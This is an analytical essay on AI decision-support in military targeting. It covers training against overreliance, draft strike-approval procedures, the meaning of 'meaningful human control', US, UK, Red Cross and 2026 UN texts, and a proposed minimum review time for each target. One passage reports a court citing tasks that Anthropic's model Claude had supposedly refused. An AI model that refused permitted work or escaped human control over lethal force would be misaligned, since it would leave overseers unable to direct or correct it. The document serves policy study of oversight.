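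*A Taste of Armageddon*, an article in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, discusses whether armed forces are obliged to replace soldiers with machines to prevent moral injury. If Alexander is right, replacing soldiers would not spare operators who feel that the machine's killings are their own. Enmeshment would not protect operators' judgement, because an operator can lack the skill to stop a strike and still be haunted by it for years.

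### Training with and without the software

Vallor also sees a chance of moral upskilling. Software could show soldiers morally important facts about a battlefield, or tell them how well their past decisions fit their own standards of restraint. A commander might learn, for instance, that she approves strikes on houses far more often at the end of a long shift. This would give officers some of the feedback they now lack. Vallor is less hopeful in a later chapter, *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), which warns that automation may no longer create richer work for people, as it eventually did in the past. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe one way this could happen in an army. Leaders impressed by fast software may cut the time and staff available for difficult judgements.

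Ringquist and Thompson recommend that officers practise planning both with and without AI, and that armies train them against overreliance. Practising without AI also has a purely military purpose, since units may lose access to their software in a war. Alexander would add ethical dilemmas involving AI to exercises and hold regular discussions in units. These measures address the loss of practice, and they take up training days but no time during an operation. Neither article reports a trial of these proposals.

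Vallor doubts that simulations have enough moral gravity to build real virtue. They could still teach people to notice details such as the painted walls and football pitch at the Minab school. The instructors determine whether simulations also teach officers to question a category. If an exercise comes with a target list that nobody may challenge, trainees will learn to check names against it.

The Aristotelian account may discourage questions about aims. Ringquist and Thompson quote Aristotle: "We deliberate not about ends but about means." They add that good deliberation requires a proper orientation towards the good, so they don't think a wise officer would serve just any aim. But the training they describe concerns how staffs plan, and an officer could do it very well without ever asking why the campaign needs 1,000 targets on its first day.

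### Procedures for a ninety-second decision

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, begins with a commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike. A partner country's software has recommended the target with a confidence of 0.94, and the commander's legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. Australian doctrine has no settled procedure for this, so the article includes five draft procedures that units could try.

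| Draft procedure | Failure it addresses | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data, and the commander acknowledges each | Approving a target without knowing what the recommendation rests on | Part of the 90 seconds |
| Staff flag a recommendation if the training data is of unknown origin or from a partner, or if the model has changed recently | Treating every output as equally reliable | Little before the strike, more paperwork afterwards |
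| A second person must authorise strikes above a set level of risk | One person's haste or error | Each unit sets a maximum delay |
| The legal officer asks five set questions | Skipping a legal duty | At most 30 seconds in the scenario |
| The unit reviews the strike and keeps a record of the model and the evidence | Repeating a mistake | None before the strike |

The article offers these proposals as drafts and reports no results. Five questions in thirty seconds leaves six seconds for each question and its answer. That may be enough for the first question, whether the evidence shows a lawful target without the AI, if someone has examined the evidence beforehand. Nobody can weigh civilian lives against military advantage in six seconds, so an officer who quickly answers "yes" to the question on proportionality either made that judgement earlier or has not made it at all.

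Reading the confidence score aloud might even do harm. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that AI classifiers can be highly confident when they are wrong, and a commander who repeats "point nine four" may trust the number more. Vallor notes that templates and decision trees can deskill officers even without a machine, so every script of this kind carries that risk. The Cove's article recognises part of the problem when it distinguishes between whether an officer followed the procedure and whether the officer was still thinking clearly.

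The last of the legal officer's five questions is what the commander would ask if they had ten more seconds. It has no set answer, so it could raise a doubt that the other four do not cover. But if the commander would ask who put this man on the list, someone needs time to find out. The article ends by reminding officers that they can say no.

The reviews after strikes have the best chance of exposing a bad category. One dead rescue worker may look like an isolated mistake, but units would send their records to a higher headquarters, which could see from 30 of them that the model classifies rescue workers as fighters. The draft record lists the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any flag on the training data, but it would also need an independent account of who died.

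### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

An analyst who sees the label "naval facility" may look only for signs of a navy in a photograph. To prevent this, a staff could show her the photograph first, have her write down what she thinks the building is, and only then show her the label. At Minab, an analyst who wrote "school" would have created a disagreement with the label that somebody had to resolve.

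At ten minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one day's work for 14 analysts on 12-hour shifts. That is feasible before a planned campaign, but not when a decision is needed within ninety seconds. In the experiments with West Point cadets and Californian volunteers, every participant answered before seeing the advice, so the results can't show whether answering first helped. A trial would need a second group that saw the machine's answer at the start.

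The method works only if a person can interpret the evidence. An analyst can recognise a playground, but she can hardly read a year of phone records and form her own view of whether their owner is a fighter. The method would also fail if she shared the assumptions built into the software. If she and the developers both counted policemen as fighters, her judgement would match the software's output, and nobody would notice that the classification was open to question.

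### Old data, dissenters and AI critics

A screen could show when a person last verified each target and what nobody has checked, such as whether people sleep in the building, so that staff don't mistake a missing warning for a completed check. Staff could read this in seconds, though acting on it may take hours. In operations, the checking function that Palantir added to Maven after Minab reportedly caught some anomalies, but commanders had reportedly dismissed earlier alerts about old records. A stricter version would remove a target with an old record from the list until a named officer had either checked it again or written down why the record was good enough. Even then, the date would only help people apply the existing categories correctly.

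Assigning someone to argue against a target addresses a different failure, in which everyone in the room shares an assumption. The role lets a junior officer object without seeming disloyal, though colleagues may discount her objections because making them is her job. Spending half an hour on each target would be reasonable for a planned strike but impossible for most urgent ones. Speaking up does not always prevent a mistake. The officer on the Vincennes said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the ship still shot it down. A staff could test the idea in an exercise by hiding a false assumption in the target list and comparing teams with and without a dissenter.

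A dissenter would be more likely to raise questions about categories if she argued against the whole list. She could ask who chose the threshold, why the list includes payroll clerks, and what the campaign is supposed to achieve by hitting so many places. One such argument might take a day and cover thousands of targets. She would need the authority to delay the list, or direct access to someone who had it.

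AI could help officers scrutinise targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out, in a discussion of ammunition supply, that staffs can use the time software saves either to act faster or to review plans and explore alternatives. A targeting staff could spend some of it asking a language model for the best case against each target. Staff would need minutes to read and check each case, even if the model wrote it in seconds. The Israeli strike-approval experiment offers little guidance on this use, because its explanations accompanied recommendations to strike. A model that relied on the same database would also have called the Minab school a naval facility. If the model objected to every target, staff would soon stop reading its objections.

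Having the software rebuild the list under a different definition might be more useful. If 6,000 names on a list of 30,000 disappeared when the staff stopped counting police officers as fighters, the commander would know how much of the list depends on that one choice. Software could do this quickly if the records identify who is a police officer. Someone on the staff would still have to think of asking for it, and the commander would have to be willing to lose 6,000 targets.

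## Meaningful human control as a legal rule

A procedure that a unit adopts for itself lasts only as long as its commander wants it. Campaigners and many governments have therefore asked for a legal rule that would bind unwilling commanders too. They want the rule to protect what they usually call "meaningful human control", which means that people keep enough understanding of a use of force, enough time, and enough power over it to be responsible for it.

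### Article 36's proposal

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. The group is named after the article of the First Additional Protocol that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. British ministers had promised that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 replied that the ministers had not explained what counted as control, and asked them to guarantee meaningful control over each attack.

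Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argue in a 2016 briefing for Article 36 that almost everyone rejects a machine that uses force with no human control. They add that a person who fires whenever a computer tells him to, without understanding what he is attacking, isn't in control either. Article 36 was campaigning against autonomous weapons, but this objection applies equally to an officer who approves names from a ranked list. In a 2013 memorandum for diplomats, the group had already asked that operators know why a system has proposed a particular object as a target.

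A rule that applies to each attack also needs a limit on what counts as one attack. If an army describes a week-long search by 50 drones as a single attack, one signature at the start covers everything the drones hit that week.

"Meaningful" has no agreed definition. At first, this helped "meaningful human control" gain support, because governments that disagreed about almost everything else could accept the phrase. The law of war already relies on words that are no more precise, such as "feasible" and "excessive". But lawyers have argued over those words for decades, in manuals and in court, and have hardly begun to do so with "meaningful".

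### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, is the most influential attempt at a definition. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, on which people can control what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. A driver who stops because the light is red controls the car, even if an automatic brake she doesn't know about would have stopped it anyway. On this theory, she has control because her action came from a process that responds to reasons and that she can recognise as her own.

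Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control over a system made up of people and machines. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, "tracing", requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for that outcome.

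Suppose an operator has a list of 40 suspected fighters, ranked by a score based on phone records. She sees a name, a score and a photograph for each, and approves 30 of them in half an hour. We can test for tracking by changing a fact that ought to matter and asking whether the result would change. Suppose the man ranked twelfth is a baker who phones the garrison every morning about its bread. His score stays the same because it depends on the calls, and the operator cannot see what they were about. He stays on the list, so the system does not track his innocence, the most important reason for sparing him. It may still track other reasons. If a drone crew later sees children at the house and calls off the strike, the system has responded to their presence.

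Tracing could also fail, even though many people were involved. A data scientist knows that the training examples included rescue workers, but not that the army will bomb people at home. The commander knows about the homes but thinks that a score of 90 means a 90 percent chance that the man is a fighter. The operator doesn't know how the developers trained the model or who chose the threshold. Together they know enough to see what is wrong with the list, but none of them knows enough alone. An army could fix this by requiring the officer who sets the threshold to learn how many non-fighters that threshold will probably put on the list, and to sign for that number.

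On this account, pressing a button is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A captain who understands her ship's automatic missile defence and switches it on in an empty stretch of sea may control it better than the operator controls the list. This makes the account a better way to judge control than counting approvals.

The account is less helpful when the people in charge have bad reasons. A commander who wants to destroy as many buildings as possible could have software that tracks this wish perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to track moral reasons, which would exclude that wish, but a commander will usually describe his own reasons as moral. A legal rule therefore has to take the relevant reasons from the law of war, not from the army using the system.

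### The American, British and Red Cross standards

The US rule requires human judgement rather than control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that more manual control is not always better. For example, a homing missile may spare bystanders whom a manually aimed one would hit. That is a good reason not to set a single level for every weapon, but the directive sets no minimum for any of them.

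It does require developers to test weapons under realistic conditions and senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive those reviews for urgent military need.

There is no public sign that the Pentagon replaced the directive in 2026. In September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the rule, and the legal scholar Aurel Sari relied on the same version in a 2026 paper on target selection. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change, but the committees need not make it public. Other policy has changed, with the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calling for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning military work around current AI, according to Military Times.

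The directive applies to weapons, so it does not cover a system such as Maven. It classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. This definition comes from the directive's 2012 version, and Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition to it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and rank targets for the operator.

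Maven is not a weapon, and the bomb used after it recommends a target is often an ordinary guided bomb. Under these definitions, the officer who approved the recommendation selected the target, even if he approved 80 in an hour. The boundary can also be arbitrary. The directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of a ranking program if engineers build it into a missile launcher, but not if they run it on a separate computer in the headquarters.

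In its 2022 policy on military AI, the British Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon in real time, because people can exercise control by setting its limits beforehand. Its general principles, including clear human responsibility, apply to all military AI, so they formally cover decision-support systems. The policy doesn't specify how much time or evidence people need to exercise that responsibility.

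The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies more on limits than on adjectives. For example, it proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of breaking the law. They would have to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, as well as civilians. The ICRC also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them.

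| | United States | United Kingdom | Red Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Appropriate levels of human judgement | Context-appropriate human involvement | Human control, backed by bans and limits |
| Can limits set beforehand be enough? | Yes | Yes | Only for attacks on certain military objects |
| Status | Pentagon policy | Government policy | Proposal for a treaty |
| Software that only proposes targets | Outside the directive | Under general AI principles | Outside the proposed weapon bans |

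### The definition agreed in September 2026

Governments have negotiated over autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, its expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible agreement. The elements include a working definition of autonomous weapons, which diplomats call a "characterization" because some governments do not want it to bind them later.

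It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon with an automatic mode therefore appears to fit this description even if its crew normally approves each shot.

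The chair also clarified that a system can fall outside the definition if officers have picked out a particular formation of vehicles and the system attacks only that formation. If they tell it to attack any military truck in a valley, it falls inside the definition, because the system decides which objects belong to the category. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia shows how governments might exploit this distinction. Russia could argue that its operators had selected the petrol station and the software only looked for the best place to hit it, while critics could answer that the software was choosing among propane tanks.

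An operator who approves each name on a list is intervening, so a decision-support system normally falls outside too. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reached that conclusion about an earlier draft. The final September text may reach a little further, because it covers components "operating together", while earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" ones. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this could include sensors and analytical software that might feed information to an autonomous weapon, and that states might then have to review such software as part of a weapon. It is unclear whether the negotiators intended this. Even on that reading, Maven would be covered when it passed targets to a weapon that attacks by itself, but not when it passed them to an officer with three minutes to decide.

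### What the UN text requires of people

By the end of 2025, the GGE on LAWS, as the expert group is known, had a draft calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The version before delegates in September explained in some detail what this meant. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists its main components:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack meets legal obligations and ethical considerations
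- limits on the scale, duration, area, types of target and number of attacks
- an assurance that only a human can change the targets and the mission parameters
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

These are useful because an inspector could check most of them. Finding out whether a drone had a working recall signal is easier than deciding whether its operator's judgement was "appropriate".

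Delegates then argued over the word order. The new wording, "control and human judgment", attaches "human" only to judgement, and Human Rights Watch wanted it attached to both. Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control. The title of a discussion on 1 September, which UNODA lists among the session's side events, had already included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

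According to Human Rights Watch, the final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But it refers only to the law of war, no longer to international law in general, which would include human rights law. It also omits ethical considerations and the design and development of weapons. Governments may interpret the remaining text quite narrowly. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control create no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

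Türkiye is right that a useful rule could not demand constant control of every weapon. The captain with the missile defence system, for example, does not need it. But if the clause adds nothing to existing law, armies can keep deciding for themselves how much control that law requires.

### The November 2026 review conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries backed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

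The members gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The conference president said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted such a treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the outcome, noting that in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations.

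Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the convention. In the 1990s, governments that wanted a full ban on landmines took this route and wrote their own treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty led many other armies to destroy their stocks. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make them less acceptable without binding the countries most likely to build them in large numbers.

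Governments discuss decision-support systems in a separate and weaker process. In June 2026, they held informal UN exchanges on military AI, which covers more than autonomous weapons. These exchanges are the more natural place to discuss target lists, but they do not produce rules.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A limit on autonomous weapons can easily fail to cover decision support, as an American court case shows. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused Hegseth's request to drop its restrictions on using its model Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. In March the government designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court rejected one designation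 in August as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, while an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. The government argued that Anthropic could manipulate its software. The appeals court ruled that it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates, and cited tasks that the model had supposedly refused. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely. Whatever the court decides, a ban on fully autonomous use would still allow Claude to rank targets in Maven, because a person approves the strike.

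### Schwarz's argument that control is an illusion

Schwarz doubts that better wording would help. In a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and the problem of meaningful human control, she argued that AI targeting systems gradually remove the conditions people need to act as moral agents. She drew on the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people may lose effective control of fast machines because human action is slow.

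She identified three limits. The cognitive limit is that people cannot absorb as much information as the machine processes, and tend to defer to its output. The epistemic limit is that they often cannot find out how it reached that output, or predict what it will do next. The temporal limit is that the machine produces results faster than anyone can think about them. These limits reinforce one another. Analysts who don't understand a score need longer to check it, and the less time they have, the more they depend on it.

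If Schwarz is right, a treaty that requires human control could do harm by letting governments describe a weapon as controlled just because someone sat in front of it. That person would also be easy to blame.

The argument fits a three-minute review like Christo's very well. It fits planned attacks such as the Minab strike less well, because commanders decide how much time to allow, and people can recognise a football pitch without understanding AI. People also do not always defer to software, as the Israeli strike-approval experiment showed.

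The epistemic limit is harder to remove. Giving an analyst a whole day will not help if nobody can explain why the model rated a man so highly and she has no other way to investigate him. But this does not show that control is impossible in general, because an army could rule out attacks based on evidence that no person can assess. Schwarz's argument is therefore a stronger reason to forbid certain uses of AI than to give up on control.

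### Suchman on democratic control

Suchman argued in 2025 that human control should extend beyond the operator and the weapon to democratic decisions about whether to fight, against whom and for what purpose. Even an analyst with all the time and evidence she needs may be working through a target list for a campaign that the public never had a chance to debate.

This point matters more when attacks are fast. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a US president who sends forces into hostilities without a declaration of war has 48 hours to report to Congress. US forces hit their first 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. A legislature that learns of a war through such a report can still stop later strikes, but it has less left to decide when an army can attack so many targets in a day.

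Democratic control would not guarantee restraint, because voters sometimes support brutal wars. The law of war also deliberately separates how an army fights from whether it should be fighting. Soldiers must spare civilians whether they are defending their country or fighting on the unjust side. If a rule on human control depended on whether a war was legitimate, each government would declare its own war legitimate and its own control sufficient.

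Suchman's argument is more useful as a demand on legislatures than as a test for a particular strike. A parliament cannot approve targets one by one, but it can require the armed forces to disclose the assumptions that an operator is least able to question: whom they count as a fighter, how they set thresholds and how many civilians they expect to kill. It can also refuse to fund a system whose makers won't answer questions about them.

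### A minimum of time, information and power to refuse

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that the person making the final decision often lacks enough information, enough time or the ability to challenge the system. Military Times quotes her as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." The law could require each of these three conditions in a form that an inspector can check.

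An army could find the minimum review time by hiding 50 known civilians in a list of suspects and trying several time limits. Suppose reviewers catch 20 of the 50 with one minute per name, 40 with ten minutes, 47 with 20 minutes, and 48 with 40 minutes. Twenty minutes would be a sensible minimum, because reviewers given twice as long catch only one more civilian. The army would have to repeat the test for each kind of evidence, and someone outside the targeting staff should choose the civilians, so that they aren't all easy to spot.

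The minimum then limits how many targets the staff can approve:

targets per day = reviewers × working hours × 60 ÷ minutes per target

Thirty reviewers who each work eight hours a day and spend 20 minutes on each target can review at most 720 targets a day. A commander who wants to attack 1,000 has to find 12 more reviewers or attack fewer targets. The limit stays the same even if software proposes 10,000 targets a day. The rule therefore restrains the total amount of force to some extent, unlike a check on each separate strike.

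The reviewer has to see the evidence itself as well as the score. The reviewer should also see the date of the last human check, the threshold the staff are using, and how often the model has been wrong in this war. If nobody can present the evidence in a form that a person can assess, the score could still be a reason to investigate someone, but not to attack them. This requirement would meet much of Schwarz's epistemic objection. It would also rule out some of the uses that make the software attractive, since an army buys a model for phone records because nobody can read them all.

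Power to refuse means that a target comes off the list when a reviewer rejects it. A senior officer could restore it only by giving a signed, written reason. Reviewers would need protection from quotas and from bad performance reports for refusing too often. They should also be able to object to a whole category of targets, for instance by reporting that the list seems to include rescue workers, and the officer responsible for the threshold would have to reply. Without this power, reviewers would check each name carefully, but nobody would question the list itself.

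The obvious military objection is that some attacks leave no time. A ship's crew cannot spend 20 minutes on an incoming missile. The rule could exempt defences against missiles and shells, provided people choose where and for how long the automatic mode runs. The exemption would need to be narrow, because commanders under pressure will tend to see most situations as emergencies. It would still leave some danger, because a crew can mistake an aircraft for a missile, as the Patriot crew that killed the two British airmen did.

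A second objection is that an army that follows the rule could lose to one that doesn't. This is somewhat persuasive for a war between equals, when a 20-minute delay may let a rocket launcher escape and fire again. It is much less persuasive for targets that cannot move, such as the building in Minab, or for a campaign whose timing the attacker chooses. The rule could set a shorter minimum for mobile weapons that are about to fire and are far from any homes. Regulation by level of risk could help draw such distinctions, as long as no rating reduced the minimum to zero.

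Enforcement is probably the greatest difficulty. The standard depends on a log of how long each review took, what the reviewer saw and who overruled a refusal. At the same hearing, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged lawmakers to ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. The Pentagon has been losing some of the means to do this. In May 2026 its inspector general found that the Pentagon had stopped funding a data platform on civilian harm, and that a senior committee on the subject had stopped meeting. An army could also falsify its logs, or let reviewers leave a file open for 20 minutes while they do something else. Planted civilians would expose the second trick, because a reviewer who is not reading will miss them.

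A country can adopt such a rule without waiting for the negotiations in Geneva. A defence ministry could issue it as an order, and a legislature could make it a condition of funding. The rule should cover any software that proposes people or places to attack, because one limited to weapons would leave the same gap as Directive 3000.09.
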